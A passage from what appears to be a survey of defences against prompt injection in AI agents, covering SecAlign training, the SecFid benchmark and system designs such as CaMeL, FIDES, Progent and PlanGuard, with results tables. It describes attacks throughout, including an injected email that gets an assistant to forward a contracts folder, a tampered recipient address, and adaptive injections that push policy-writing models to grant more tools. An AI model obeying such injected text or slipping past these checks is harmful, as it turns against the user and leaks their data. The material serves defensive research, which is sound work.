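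Building the training examples only takes joining strings together, whereas training a model on human preferences normally requires people to compare answers. In about a tenth of the examples, a fake answer and imitation delimiters come before the added instruction, as in StruQ.

The training algorithm is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which developers also use to fit models to human preferences. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model behaves badly. For one example the loss is

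*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*_θ(*y*_w | *x*) / *π*_ref(*y*_w | *x*) ) − log( *π*_θ(*y*_l | *x*) / *π*_ref(*y*_l | *x*) ) ] ),

where

- *x* is the whole input, including the injected instruction;
- *y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l the rejected one (w and l stand for "winning" and "losing");
- *π*_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* after input *x*, and θ stands for its weights;
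- *π*_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before the training;
- *β* is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference in brackets, and SecAlign uses 0.1;
- σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose training has made the preferred response about 7.4 times as likely as at the start, a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected response about a twentieth as likely, a log-ratio of −3. The difference is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by *β* gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If only the preferred response's likelihood had changed, the loss would have fallen only to about 0.60.

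The DPO loss flattens out as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses grows, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. A simpler loss that only subtracted one log-probability from the other could keep falling without limit as the rejected response became less likely, and models trained that way tend to produce incoherent text.

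Including the rejected response in training made a large difference. On Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected response to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to −300 without making the preferred response less likely. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign versions of Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The best optimised attack succeeded 1% of the time on the Mistral model and 8% on the Llama model, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. Chen and colleagues found no loss of utility.

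### Meta SecAlign

Only 208 of the 805 general requests in that utility test came with any data. The test could therefore hardly show whether SecAlign had made the model worse at using data, which an agent does at almost every step.

Meta SecAlign, which Berkeley and Meta researchers released in July 2025, scales the method up to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and changes it in three ways.

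A chat template is the fixed layout that labels each part of a conversation as coming from the system, the user or the model. Meta SecAlign adds an "input" role for untrusted data and keeps the user role for trusted instructions. An application has to put its tool results in the input role to get the protection.

SecAlign always put the added instruction at the end of the data, so a model could do well in training by ignoring whatever comes last, without learning anything about instructions. This shortcut would fail when an injection comes earlier, and it would also make an agent overlook useful information at the end of a tool result. When the injection's position is random, ignoring the end of the data no longer lowers the loss.

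The answers in the public dataset come largely from older and weaker models, so training a strong model to prefer them can also make its own answers more like theirs in style and quality. Meta SecAlign instead has the starting model write both the preferred and the rejected responses. The two then differ mainly in which instruction they answer, which is the difference the training is meant to teach.

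Training the 70B model on the resulting 19,157 pairs takes seven hours on eight high-end graphics processors. In the July 2025 results, the attack success rate on AlpacaFarm, the set of 208 documents, fell from 93.8% to 1.4%. On SEP, which has about 9,000 documents with a different injection in each, it fell from 88.4% to 4.8%. Utility losses were small.

The latest version of the paper applies the original SecAlign recipe to the same 70B model and shows how much the older utility test missed. In the table, WASP is a set of web-browsing tasks, and all the AgentDojo runs also use sandwiching.

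| Measure, Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo utility under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success rate | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| SEP utility | 62.1% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| SEP attack success rate | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

With the original recipe, the agent completed only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, so its attack success rate of zero is little evidence that it resists prompt injection. The SEP attack figures are not comparable with those from July 2025 because Chen and colleagues changed the scoring. They now count an attack on a document as successful if any of six phrasings works.

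Meta SecAlign's large gain in AgentDojo utility is specific to this model. The undefended Llama 3.3 often got stuck in loops or failed to write a valid tool call, and the training happened to fix both problems, though Chen and colleagues could not determine why. Three other models give a better idea of the usual effect on utility, which fell by one to two percentage points on AgentDojo. On Qwen3.6 27B, for example, utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

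A developer can also adjust the strength of the defence after training. Meta SecAlign leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them, so that a weight matrix *W* becomes

*W* + (*α* / *r*) *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two small learned matrices, *r* is their rank (a measure of how large the correction can be) and *α* is a scaling factor. Setting *α* to zero restores the undefended model. Raising it step by step lowered attack success across six benchmarks, with only a small loss of average utility.

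Chen and colleagues note that attackers who optimise their injections against Meta SecAlign still often succeed. The defence also assumes that the application knows which text to trust, so it offers no protection when the agent has to work out for itself which part of its input to follow.

### Checking actions against the user's task

StruQ and SecAlign train models on injections built in a few fixed ways. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind AttriGuard) think the resulting models learn what such injections look like. In one of their examples, the injection is a first-person account of finished work that contains the attacker's request with no commands around it. Because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but cannot change what the user asked for, He, Wang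 and colleagues train the model to check its own actions against the user's task.

The RETA method has the model write out its reasoning after each tool result and before its next tool call. During training, a separate language model judges whether this reasoning identifies any attempt in the latest result to draw the agent away from the user's task, and whether it shows that the planned calls follow from that task alone. In the inbox example, fetching the emails follows from a request for a summary, but forwarding the contracts folder doesn't.

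He et al. first tried the idea with simple imitation training on Qwen3 4B, a small model. Training on attacks without reasoning cut the success rate of unfamiliar static attacks on AgentDojo from 33.3% to 19.6%, and training with reasoning cut it to 4.2%. Utility without an attack dropped from 61.9% to 49.5% when the training left out reasoning, but only to 54.6% when it included reasoning.

Adding more attacks to the training data can make a model more vulnerable. In one experiment, an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for success settled on two patterns that worked and kept producing variations of them. A defender trained on its output got worse against one unfamiliar family of attacks, which succeeded 30.7% of the time instead of 25.7%.

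RETA therefore also rewards the attacker for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and software compares the description with a growing catalogue of earlier strategies. The less the catalogue accounts for a new injection, the higher the reward. The evidence that this reward helps is thin. Over five phases of training, attack success on a held-out test fell from 50% to 20% with the variety reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it, but the two runs started far apart and ended close together.

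The last stage trains the defender on the collected attacks with reinforcement learning. Each complete run is scored on whether the defender completes the user's task, rejects the injected one and gives sound reasons. He and colleagues then attacked the finished models with six adaptive methods. On average, 2.92% of the attacks succeeded on one model and 3.75% on the other, and no method succeeded more than 10% of the time. These results are good, but the models are small and each was tested on only 40 cases, so the averages represent 7 and 9 successes in 240 attacks.

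Requiring every action to follow from the user's task alone is awkward for agents whose job involves taking directions from what they read. A coding agent may need to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests whether command-line agents can follow useful directions and ignore irrelevant ones mixed in with them. Existing injection defences mostly failed to help. Methods that only changed the prompt kept more of the useful behaviour but did less to stop agents from following the irrelevant directions. Task Shield, which has the model itself judge whether each direction serves the user's goal, worked only with models that were already good at telling the difference. None of the defences tested used a model trained as RETA is, so such training might do better.

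This kind of training does not protect a model from false statements, and neither does parsing results or tracing causes. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that reads a false claim about a competing product while choosing software to install. A model trained with SecAlign would treat the claim as data, as intended, and would still be misled.

### Text that the model silently drops

A model that doesn't follow an injected instruction may have treated it as ordinary text or skipped it. Both count as failed attacks when measuring the attack success rate. The difference rarely matters in a summary, but a translation that skips the instruction would be missing a sentence, and a reader who doesn't know the original wouldn't notice. Harmless documents are full of sentences that look like instructions, such as requests in emails, steps in manuals and obligations in contracts.

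Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark called SecFid to tell the two apart. Each test puts a question into the data, chosen so that the model's output reveals what it did with the question. In one test, the task is to list all the universities in a document that mentions two, and the planted question asks which state Stanford University is in. The possible results are:

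- the model answers "California", so it followed the question as an instruction;
- the model adds Stanford to the list, so it processed the question as data, which is correct because the task covers the whole text;
- the model lists only the original two, so it ignored the question.

SecFid has 1,168 such tests, covering counting, extracting names, translating and editing. Security is the share of tests in which the model does not answer the planted question. Fidelity is the share in which it does not ignore the question.

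The table includes three other defences that require training. DefensiveTokens puts a few specially trained tokens in front of the input. ISE and ASIDE change how the network represents each token, depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. The last column is the share of tests in which the model treated the question as data.

| Model | Security | Fidelity | Processed as data |
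|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| with ISE | 86.0% | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| with ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% | 39.6% |
| with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| with Meta SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| with Meta SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |

Hermon and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between security and fidelity, since none of the 48 configurations they tested scored high on both. Commercial models mostly fell between the extremes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% on security and 67.7% on fidelity, and GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% and 83.2%. Letting models reason for longer raised security, by an average of 12.6 points at the highest setting, but barely changed fidelity.

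The fidelity score makes undefended models look better than they are, however. A model that drops its task and answers "California" has not ignored the planted question, so the test doesn't count against its fidelity, although the output is useless. The last column is a fairer measure, and Meta SecAlign beats the undefended model on it at both sizes. Of the 574 tests in which the undefended 8B model followed the planted question, Meta SecAlign processed the question correctly in 54% and ignored it in 37%. DefensiveTokens, which has nearly the same attack success rate, processed it correctly in 27% and ignored it in 60%.

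Chen and colleagues ran a test that seems to contradict SecFid. They gave the 70B model 804 sentences phrased as commands and asked it to reword each one. The undefended model did so correctly 19.8% of the time, and Meta SecAlign 78.9%. But in that test the data contained only the command, so the model could not ignore it and still give a plausible answer. In SecFid's editing tests, where the planted question is one sentence in a longer document, the 8B version of Meta SecAlign ignored it 53.5% of the time.

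Agents did worse in tests by Hermon and colleagues, who adapted 252 scenarios in which a tool's result contains the planted text. Meta SecAlign 70B had 98.0% security but only 31.7% fidelity, while the same model without the defence had 72.2% security and 44.0% fidelity. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both had 100% security, with fidelity of 67.1% and 72.6% respectively. A model can evidently be highly secure without dropping two-thirds of such text, though the best of these still dropped more than a quarter.

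More training can recover some of what the defence loses. SecAlign's pairs teach a model to prefer the answer to the genuine instruction, but don't reward it for keeping the injected sentence as text. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8B version of Meta SecAlign further with DPO, ranking responses that processed the injected text above those that ignored it, and ranking those that followed it last. On editing tasks, which they left out of the training, the share of planted questions that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still followed fewer than 1% of them. They tested only one small model, with planted questions fixed in advance, so nobody knows yet whether the gain would hold against an attacker who adapts to the training.

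How much lost text is acceptable depends on the application. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicious sentence is an attack that would work, *C*_sec the cost of a hijacked model and *C*_fid the cost of losing a harmless sentence. Keeping the sentence has an expected cost of *p* *C*_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) *C*_fid, so dropping it is better when

*p* > *C*_fid / (*C*_fid + *C*_sec).

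If an agent makes payments, a hijack might do 99 times as much harm as dropping a legitimate sentence, so the agent should drop any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. The threshold rises to 80% for a translation service where dropping a legitimate sentence does four times as much harm as a hijack.

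## System designs that keep untrusted data from choosing actions

Even a well-trained model sometimes follows an injection, and nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. System-level designs therefore assume that an attacker can fool the model, and let ordinary software decide which actions run. Security engineers have built such software since the 1970s under the name "reference monitor", as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out. A reference monitor checks every access against a policy. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools.

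### Two models with separate jobs

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text such as emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.

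In the inbox example, the privileged model would ask the software to fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and show the user the variable that holds the summary. The stranger's line about the contracts folder reaches only the quarantined model. The line may spoil the summary, but the quarantined model can't open a folder or send anything.

The pattern is still vulnerable when an action needs a detail from the untrusted text. Willison uses the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting" to explain a later design. Bob's address might be in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to look it up there. Anyone who can edit the notes can put in their own address, and the software will send them the document while following only the steps the user asked for.

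### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", closes this gap by recording where each value came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its parts:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
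2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from a text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model like a function and stores the answer in a variable.
4. Each variable carries a label, known as a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
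5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that inspects the labels.

If the policy refuses, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user to confirm it, as the technology news site TechSpot explains.

For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = get_last_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
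title   = ask_quarantined("title of the document Bob asked for", notes)
doc     = find_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

Suppose the user, Bob and Carol can read and edit the notes, and the user, Bob and Dave can access the document. An attacker who has broken into Carol's account has replaced Bob's address in the notes. The policy for `send_email` allows any address that the user typed. It allows an address from another source only if the recipient may already read the attachment.

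| Variable | Where the value came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that others can edit, so untrusted | User, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | `notes`, so untrusted | User, Bob, Carol |
| `title` | `notes`, so untrusted | User, Bob, Carol |
| `doc` | The document store, but `title` determined which document, so untrusted | User, Bob |

Only people who may read both `title` and the stored document may read `doc`, which excludes Carol and Dave. When the program reaches its last line, `address` holds the attacker's address. The interpreter blocks the email because that address didn't come from the user and its owner may not read `doc`, so it doesn't need to recognise the change as an attack. If `address` held Bob's real address, the interpreter would allow the email.

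This policy would also stop the legitimate email if Bob did not yet have access to the document, and the user would have to confirm the send. If the attacker changes the title instead of the address, the policy lets Bob receive the wrong document as long as he is allowed to read it.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within the threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which introduces a competing system, found a much larger loss of utility on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Turning on CaMeL's policies halved the share of tasks it completed, to 37.5%, but turning them off let some injections through. The competing system completed about twice as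 many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks on it succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a weakness in how CaMeL recovers from errors. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again with a new program that depends on the error message. The interpreter treats each new attempt as free of untrusted data, although the error message may contain some. CaMeL censors the messages to limit the danger, but this gives no formal guarantee.

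Another problem arises when one agent delegates work to another in plain language and each has its own CaMeL. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the first agent may include a value from a tool result in its instruction, and the second agent's privileged model then reads that value as part of a trusted request. The paper's extended interpreter passes such values separately, as variables whose contents the second agent's privileged model never sees.

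### FIDES and information-flow labels

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan before the agent reads any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES tracks what the model has seen.

Every value has a label with two parts, and so does the conversation as a whole. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the value. Anything derived from two values *x* and *y* is untrusted if either of them is, and its readers are

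readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

the people who may read both. Software then enforces two basic rules, alone or in combination depending on the tool:

- a consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the model chose it in a trusted conversation;
- a call that sends a value *a* to a set of recipients *R* may run only if *R* ⊆ readers(*a*), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read it.

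An ordinary agent is of little use under these rules. Once it reads one untrusted email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the agent can no longer make a payment. With GPT-4o, enforcing the rules on such an agent cut utility from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

FIDES avoids much of this loss by hiding untrusted data in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, while leaving trusted data visible. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without opening it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

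Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can't know whether to create the event without learning something from the emails, so it proceeds like this:

1. It fetches the emails, and FIDES puts the text into a variable.
2. The quarantined model determines whether the text contains a meeting request. The software restricts its output to true or false.
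3. The agent opens this one-bit answer.
4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

One bit is too little to carry an injected instruction, so a policy can reasonably allow it. Whoever wrote the email can still determine the bit and the details of the event. Costa and colleagues ran their AgentDojo tests without the output restriction because few of the tasks need it.

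In those tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent with GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the policies were off and none when they were on. However, the labelling gave FIDES an advantage. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it, and a company deploying FIDES would not know in advance where attacks will appear. The policy for payments also checked only the decision to pay, not the labels on the arguments. The agent could therefore pay a false account number from an invoice if it passed the number in a variable. A stricter policy could require a trusted recipient, as Costa and colleagues suggest for messages.

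### Progent

Developers have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL or FIDES, but Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to one person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. It then proposes changes as results come in. For each proposed policy *P*′, a solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula holds) compares it with the current policy *P* and checks whether, for every possible tool call *c*,

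*P*′ allows *c* ⇒ *P* allows *c*.

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. Alice's email asks it to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. Adding the tools for this is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the account name, restricting Slack messages to that account is a narrowing. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the policy follows this instruction and tries to add permission to send email, that would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

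On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every policy expansion in this test to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the result. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of all expansions reduced it to 0%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have little to do.

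Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained utility. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a later test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and handwritten policies. In that test, no attack succeeded, and utility under attack was 59.7% on banking tasks and 88.5% on office tasks.

Progent checks the arguments of a call but doesn't track where they came from. A rule that allows emails to Bob with any content also allows one that contains another client's contract.

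### PlanGuard

PlanGuard also leaves the agent as it is. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, add an isolated planner, a model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It lists the actions the task should need. The agent reads whatever it likes, and PlanGuard compares each action it attempts with the list:

- if the tool and all its arguments match an entry, the action runs;
- if the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the action;
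- if the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

The last check is necessary because the planner might write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek". When PlanGuard blocked every mismatch, it raised false alarms in 27% of cases in one part of the test and 38% in the other. When the model judged the mismatches instead, the overall false alarm rate was 1.5%.

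Gong and Deng tested the defence on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks, and have not published AgentDojo results. They told the agent to obey commands in tool results so that the model's own resistance to injection would not hide the effect of the defence. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to 0%. InjecAgent has separate sets of tools for users and attackers, so blocking tools that are not on the list accounts for most of the drop. Attacks that change the arguments of a permitted call are harder to stop. When a user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not its recipient. The model that checks the arguments also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which an injection may already have influenced.

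### What the designs cost in utility

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent revise its plan to preserve utility. For each tool call, the main agent starts a worker agent with a separate context. The worker reads the raw result and returns only values in a format set in advance. On AgentDojo, this isolation alone held the attack success rate to 2.19%, and additional checks lowered it to 0.78%. A text value in the right format may still contain an injection, so AGENTSYS offers a weaker guarantee than a plan that data cannot change.

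The table compares AgentDojo utility with and without each defence. The FIDES figures are averages across its four settings, and the Progent figures come from the experiment by Narisetty and colleagues described below.

| System and model | Condition | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o3 | Under attack | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | No attack | 84% | 50% |
| FIDES, o1 | No attack | 84% | 61% |
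| Progent, Qwen2.5 7B | Under attack | 45% | 27% |
| AGENTSYS | No attack | 63.5% | 64.4% |

The rows differ in models, tasks and conditions, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES gains 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1 over an ordinary agent under the same policies, but compared with an undefended agent, it loses 34 and 23 percentage points respectively. The smaller loss with o1 suggests that part of the problem is the model's difficulty working with variables, which should lessen with the stronger models of late 2026. Other failures are deliberate, such as refusing to follow payment instructions in a file.

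### What the guarantees cover

All four designs trust the user's request, and each of them guarantees something narrower than "no prompt injection":

| System | What the software guarantees | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add a tool call to a program, and its values reach a tool only if the policy permits | Correct labels, policies and interpreter |
| FIDES | Untrusted text in the conversation cannot trigger a consequential call, and data does not flow directly to people who may not read it | Correct labels and policies |
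| Progent | The set of allowed calls does not grow without approval | A sound initial policy and a careful approver |
| PlanGuard | The agent cannot use a tool that is missing from the isolated plan | A correct plan, and a model's judgement of the arguments |

None of these designs guarantees that the text an agent produces is correct. In FIDES, an email can instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent will deliver it. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent praise a particular hotel, which breaks no rule because the agent only writes text for the user. FIDES keeps the "untrusted" label on such text, so an application can warn the user.

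An attacker can also do harm through actions the policy allows, such as by using false claims to influence a purchase. These attacks get past trained models too. Shi and colleagues excluded two of them in the travel setting from their tests, arguing that even a person could not tell the false information from the true.

Policies are hard to write well. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a CaMeL policy that allows a payment only if the user specified the recipient and the recipient is allowed to see all the payment details. The policy blocks "pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" when the account number is in the email. But it permits "pay Joe back for the flowers" even if the agent got the price from a web page where an attacker had inflated it, because the policy doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

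Labels can also be wrong from the start. If an attacker persuades a user to paste malicious text into the request, all these systems treat that text as trusted. Data can leak without being sent directly. If a program visits an outside website only when the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, the site's owner learns something about the balance from the visit alone. FIDES controls only direct flows of data, because blocking indirect ones would rule out most useful work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system.

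Tasks whose steps depend on the data are the hardest to support. Costa and colleagues find that they make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. A program can contain branches for cases that the planner foresees, and FIDES can reveal a single bit. Neither is enough when a user says "do what this email asks" and the possible actions are open-ended. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who accept this restriction. They recommend constraining agents with designs that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

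### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers had validated these defences only on static tests. Detectors and trained models had also looked strong on static tests until attackers adapted to them. The criticism is slightly overstated, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. Shi and colleagues had tried three kinds of adaptive attack on Progent, including injections that told the policy-writing model to allow more tools, and found only a marginal increase in attack success. But independent testing was rare, and researchers had not agreed on a standard method.

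Static tests are also becoming less informative as models improve. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models without any defence each resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in all 20 banking cases tried. A strict list of permitted actions could not improve on that, and when there was no attack, it lowered utility from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate payment to a new recipient.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own adaptive test of Progent. They used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, to act as the agent and write the policies. They paired eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal, and ran the test three times. Their attack described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the model would add it to the policy.

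| Attack success rate | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording, meant to persuade the policy-writing model, was less persuasive to the agent. The undefended agent already resisted every attack on office tasks, so only the banking and Slack results test Progent. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

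The result is mildly encouraging because Progent held up against an attacker who knew how it worked. But Narisetty and colleagues tested a single handwritten template and did not revise it when it failed. They also did not use an optimiser or try to reach the attacker's goal entirely through permitted actions. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and they say that such defences have not been proven robust against a serious adaptive attacker.

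### Where a model still has to judge

In a position paper published in March 2026, Xiang and colleagues, some of whom have designed system-level defences, argue that a fixed plan and a fixed policy are too rigid for a general-purpose agent. In one of their examples, a user asks for last week's sales figures, but the billing service has moved to a new address. An agent following a plan written in advance would keep calling the old one. In another, a programmer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent learns which files it needs only by reading the error log, so nobody could have listed them in the initial policy.

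This problem rarely shows up in AgentDojo because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan or policy. Xiang and colleagues cite that figure from *AgentDyn* (2026), a paper by Li, Wen and colleagues on a newer benchmark. Costa and colleagues count more tasks as data-dependent, presumably because they include tasks that a program with branches could handle.

If data may change the plan, the system has to distinguish reasonable changes from malicious ones. Simple rules can forbid writing outside a folder, but they can't determine whether a new web address is relevant to the user's request. Xiang and colleagues therefore want a model to make some security decisions. The model would see a structured description of the proposed change instead of the web page or email that prompted it, and could only approve or reject the change. They accept that this gives up any absolute guarantee, and aim to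 make simple attacks fail and successful ones hard to carry out.

They make two concrete proposals:

- Before acting, the agent's model lists the instructions it intends to follow. Ordinary software looks for each one in the user's request and in the outside text. It can then block any instruction that came from outside, ask the user about it, or pass it to the restricted judge.
- A model writes a small program to check the next result before the agent uses it. If the task is to find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of a table and ignore all the surrounding prose.

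Xiang and colleagues do not test either proposal in the paper. A structured description can still contain names and addresses that an attacker chose, and a model might paraphrase an injected instruction in a way that keeps the software from finding its source. The revenue check covers only the form of the answer, so a false figure in the right cell would pass.

These designs would leave some decisions to people, because even a perfect model could not determine which emails a particular user considers "urgent". People would also decide whether a coding agent should follow instructions in a bug report to download and run a script that reproduces the fault. Running the script may be what the task requires, or it may give an attacker control of the machine, and even developers sometimes get this wrong.

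## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If a coding agent runs a malicious script from a bug report, the damage depends on what the script can reach. That could be the developer's whole machine, including every stored password, or a single disposable folder. The developer can decide what it can reach before any attack, without predicting how an injection will be worded.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to design for this situation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the Centre in December 2025, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Because this weakness may never be fully fixed in language models, the Centre's advice is to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks:

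- Assume that an attacker can make the model use any of its tools, and work out the worst result.
- Limit the model's actions with ordinary software, instead of only trying to keep malicious text out.
- When the model processes text from somebody, reduce its privileges to that person's.
- Log tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts may show up.
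- If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, consider not using a language model for the job.

In the inbox example, a stranger is not allowed to open the contracts folder, so the assistant would not be allowed to open it while reading the stranger's email. Applied strictly, the same rule would stop the assistant from checking the user's calendar to answer a stranger's request for a meeting.

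### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has the trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this flaw and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

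Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. Property C also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments.

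The email assistant has all three properties. Removing any one of them blocks the theft of the contracts, but each removal also costs the user a task:

| Property removed | What changes | Task lost |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | The assistant reads only email from trusted senders | Summarising or answering a first enquiry from a new customer |
| B, private data | The assistant works in a separate mailbox that holds nothing confidential | Answering questions from past correspondence or the user's files |
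| C, external action | The assistant writes drafts, and the user checks them before they go out | Replying to new contacts while the user is away |

For a morning summary, removing C limits the assistant least, since it can still read all twelve emails. But the developer has to block every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left in a web request, so a ban on sending email would not have stopped the leak.

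The Rule of Two leaves some risks in place. An attacker may control a trusted sender's account. An assistant without private data could still send phishing messages in its owner's name, which is why Willison, posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw, objected to a diagram that marked the combination of A and C as safe. Meta says the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of an injection, so a false summary could still get through.

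An agent can also change its properties partway through a task. In one of Meta's examples, the agent searches the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can't send out data from those systems.

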